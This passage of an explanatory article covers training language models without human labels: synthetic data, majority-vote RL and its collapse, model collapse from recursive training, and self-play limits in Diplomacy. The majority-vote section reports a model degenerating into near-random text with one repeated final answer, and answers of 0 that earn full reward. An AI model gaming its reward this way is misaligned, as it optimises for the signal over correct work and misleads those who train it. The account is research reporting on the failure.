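The human examples added only 0.4 points on GSM8K, but that closed the whole gap to RL on the full human data. They added 2.6 points in medicine and 1.6 in logical reading. RL on the full human data was still clearly better in logical reading and on clinical statements. The GSM8K result is therefore not enough to conclude that human examples hardly matter.

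GPT-4o was also far stronger than Qwen in some of these subjects. It scored 91.5% on MedQA, so part of what Qwen learned probably came from GPT-4o's greater knowledge. But Guo and colleagues got similar results on several tests when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model, wrote the questions. The model trained on those questions scored 89.8% on GSM8K, one point higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

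The answers to the synthetic questions weren't guaranteed to be correct. GPT-4o typically answered each question several times, and its most common answer counted as correct.

### When the majority is wrong

In majority-vote RL, the model being trained answers a question many times, and every attempt that ends in the most common answer gets a reward of 1. Like majority voting when a model is in use, this works if the most common answer is usually right. But here training also changes the model, which changes how it votes next time.

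Suppose 50% of a model's attempts at the 7^2026 problem end in 049 because the model wrongly assumes that the last three digits repeat every four steps. Another 30% end in the correct answer, 649, and the rest are scattered. The vote rewards 049. As in RL with a verifier, one complete update with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by e^(1/β), according to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). For β = 1, the factor is about 2.72.

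| Complete updates | Voting: wrong answer (049) | Voting: right answer (649) | Answer key: right answer (649) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 54% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 90% |

Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%, whether or not it is right. Drawing more samples only makes 049 more certain to win.

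At first, though, voting can work almost as well as an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards based on votes among its 32 attempts at each problem. On two sets of training problems, its best results on new problems matched those of RL with the correct answers. On the larger DAPO set, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while RL with the correct answers kept improving. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned a perfect reward because all the attempts agreed.

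*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on science questions. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and it received full reward for both answers.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when its score begins to fall. This brings back some human data, though much less than a full answer key. Other safeguards are meant to detect when a correct answer is disappearing from the vote. But the reward still depends on the model's own answers, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). Even in the most stable settings He and colleagues found, training broke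 down after about 1,000 steps.

### Why wrong votes can still help

The 7^2026 example follows a single problem, but RL trains on many at once, and what the model learns from one affects its answers to the others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that with typical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a problem came from that problem's own reward, and nearly all of it came from the other problems in the batch.

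Wrong votes therefore do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions. A hundred such pushes of equal size add up to about ten times a single push, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times. Correct votes tend to push in the same direction because they reward skills that many problems need.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by deliberately reversing some of the correct rewards, and found that what the errors had in common mattered far more than how many there were. Reversing 20% at random left the average direction of training unchanged. Reversing 20% by a rule based on answer length lowered the direction's agreement with correct training to 0.29, where 1 is perfect. When the same rule reversed 31%, agreement was slightly negative, so training pushed the model away from correct answers.

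They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with votes for 20 steps and tested it on new problems. Of 66 difficult problems on which its majority answer had been wrong, 13 now had a correct majority, about three times as many as expected by chance. Training with votes can therefore help correct mistakes on other problems, an effect the single-problem calculation leaves out. But training with an answer key improved the model more. Across all 500 test problems, its majority answer was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training with votes and 84.5% after training with an answer key.

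These were short runs on one model, and Wilson and colleagues don't claim that voting stays safe for longer. Their findings are consistent with the later breakdowns if mistakes gradually become more alike, and answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of a shared mistake. A widespread misconception is dangerous from the start. If a model treats the last three digits of any power as repeating every four steps, it will make the same mistake on a whole family of problems, and rewarding the majority answer on one will strengthen the mistake on the others.

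### Training on generated text again and again

A model trained on its own output can also get worse when no reward is involved. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The text got worse over the generations, and by the ninth, a passage that began with medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

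Rare content tends to disappear first. If 1% of a model's texts mention an unusual subject and the next model learns from 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions it. In that case, a model trained only on those texts cannot recover the subject. In the same study, keeping 10% of the original human text in each round prevented most of the damage.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They showed that in a simple statistical model, the error keeps growing if each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial size if the new data is added to the original data. Their experiments with language models had similar results. Keeping the human data therefore prevents collapse, but doesn't by itself improve the model.

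Filtering the generated text with a verifier can do that, because each round's check adds information, but it helps keep the solutions correct, not varied. An unusual method that appears in 1% of the correct solutions has the same 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 100, however reliable the check is. ReST-EM, the filtering method from *Beyond Human Data*, partly avoids this by starting again from the original pretrained model in each round, so losses in one round don't pass directly to the next.

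### Where other people are part of the task

Self-play can fail even when the rules are known and scoring is automatic. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because Go has two players with opposite interests, and a strategy that no opponent can beat works against everyone. Diplomacy, a board game, has seven players who form and break alliances, so how well a move works depends on what the other players expect.

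Suppose two allies can attack in the north or the south and succeed only if they choose the same place. Two copies of a program that trained together might always choose the north and never fail. If human players choose the south 90% of the time, the program will succeed with them only 10% of the time. Nothing in the rules makes one choice better, so more self-play won't reveal which one people prefer.

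Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues found this problem in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), which studied Diplomacy without conversation. Their program learned entirely by self-play and reached superhuman level in a two-player variant. But in the seven-player game, its strategy was incompatible with those of programs that had first learned from human games.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* presented a solution in 2022. The researchers first trained a network to imitate human players, then ran self-play with a penalty for moving too far from it, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. Two versions of the program, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had a higher average score than any other participant who played more than two games. Training on human data helped the program anticipate how people would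 play without limiting it to their level.

The same could apply to language models that work with people. A test suite can show that a program runs, but not whether it is laid out the way colleagues expect. That information has to come from people or from text they have written.

### Building places to practise

Much of the human work in RL now goes into building environments, which are simulated settings where a model can act and get feedback on whether it succeeded. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) gives the example of a model learning to use banking websites. The builders have to prepare for almost every step the model might take, then let it try. They also need a way to tell success from failure, such as checking the account balance or applying a rubric.

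Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers. Chetan Rane, who heads this product area there, told Kantrowitz in February 2026 that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures cover one supplier, so they don't support the headline's broader claim about most AI training. But they suggest that developers were paying for more human work on RL, even as models learned more from their own attempts.

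The builders' choices also affect what a model becomes good at. Rane said that AI companies were specializing, some in coding and others in business or consumer tasks. He thinks skills learned through RL carry over to unfamiliar situations to some extent, but with "fundamental limitations". If he is right, developers will need new environments for many new kinds of task, and Scale, which sells environments, would benefit.
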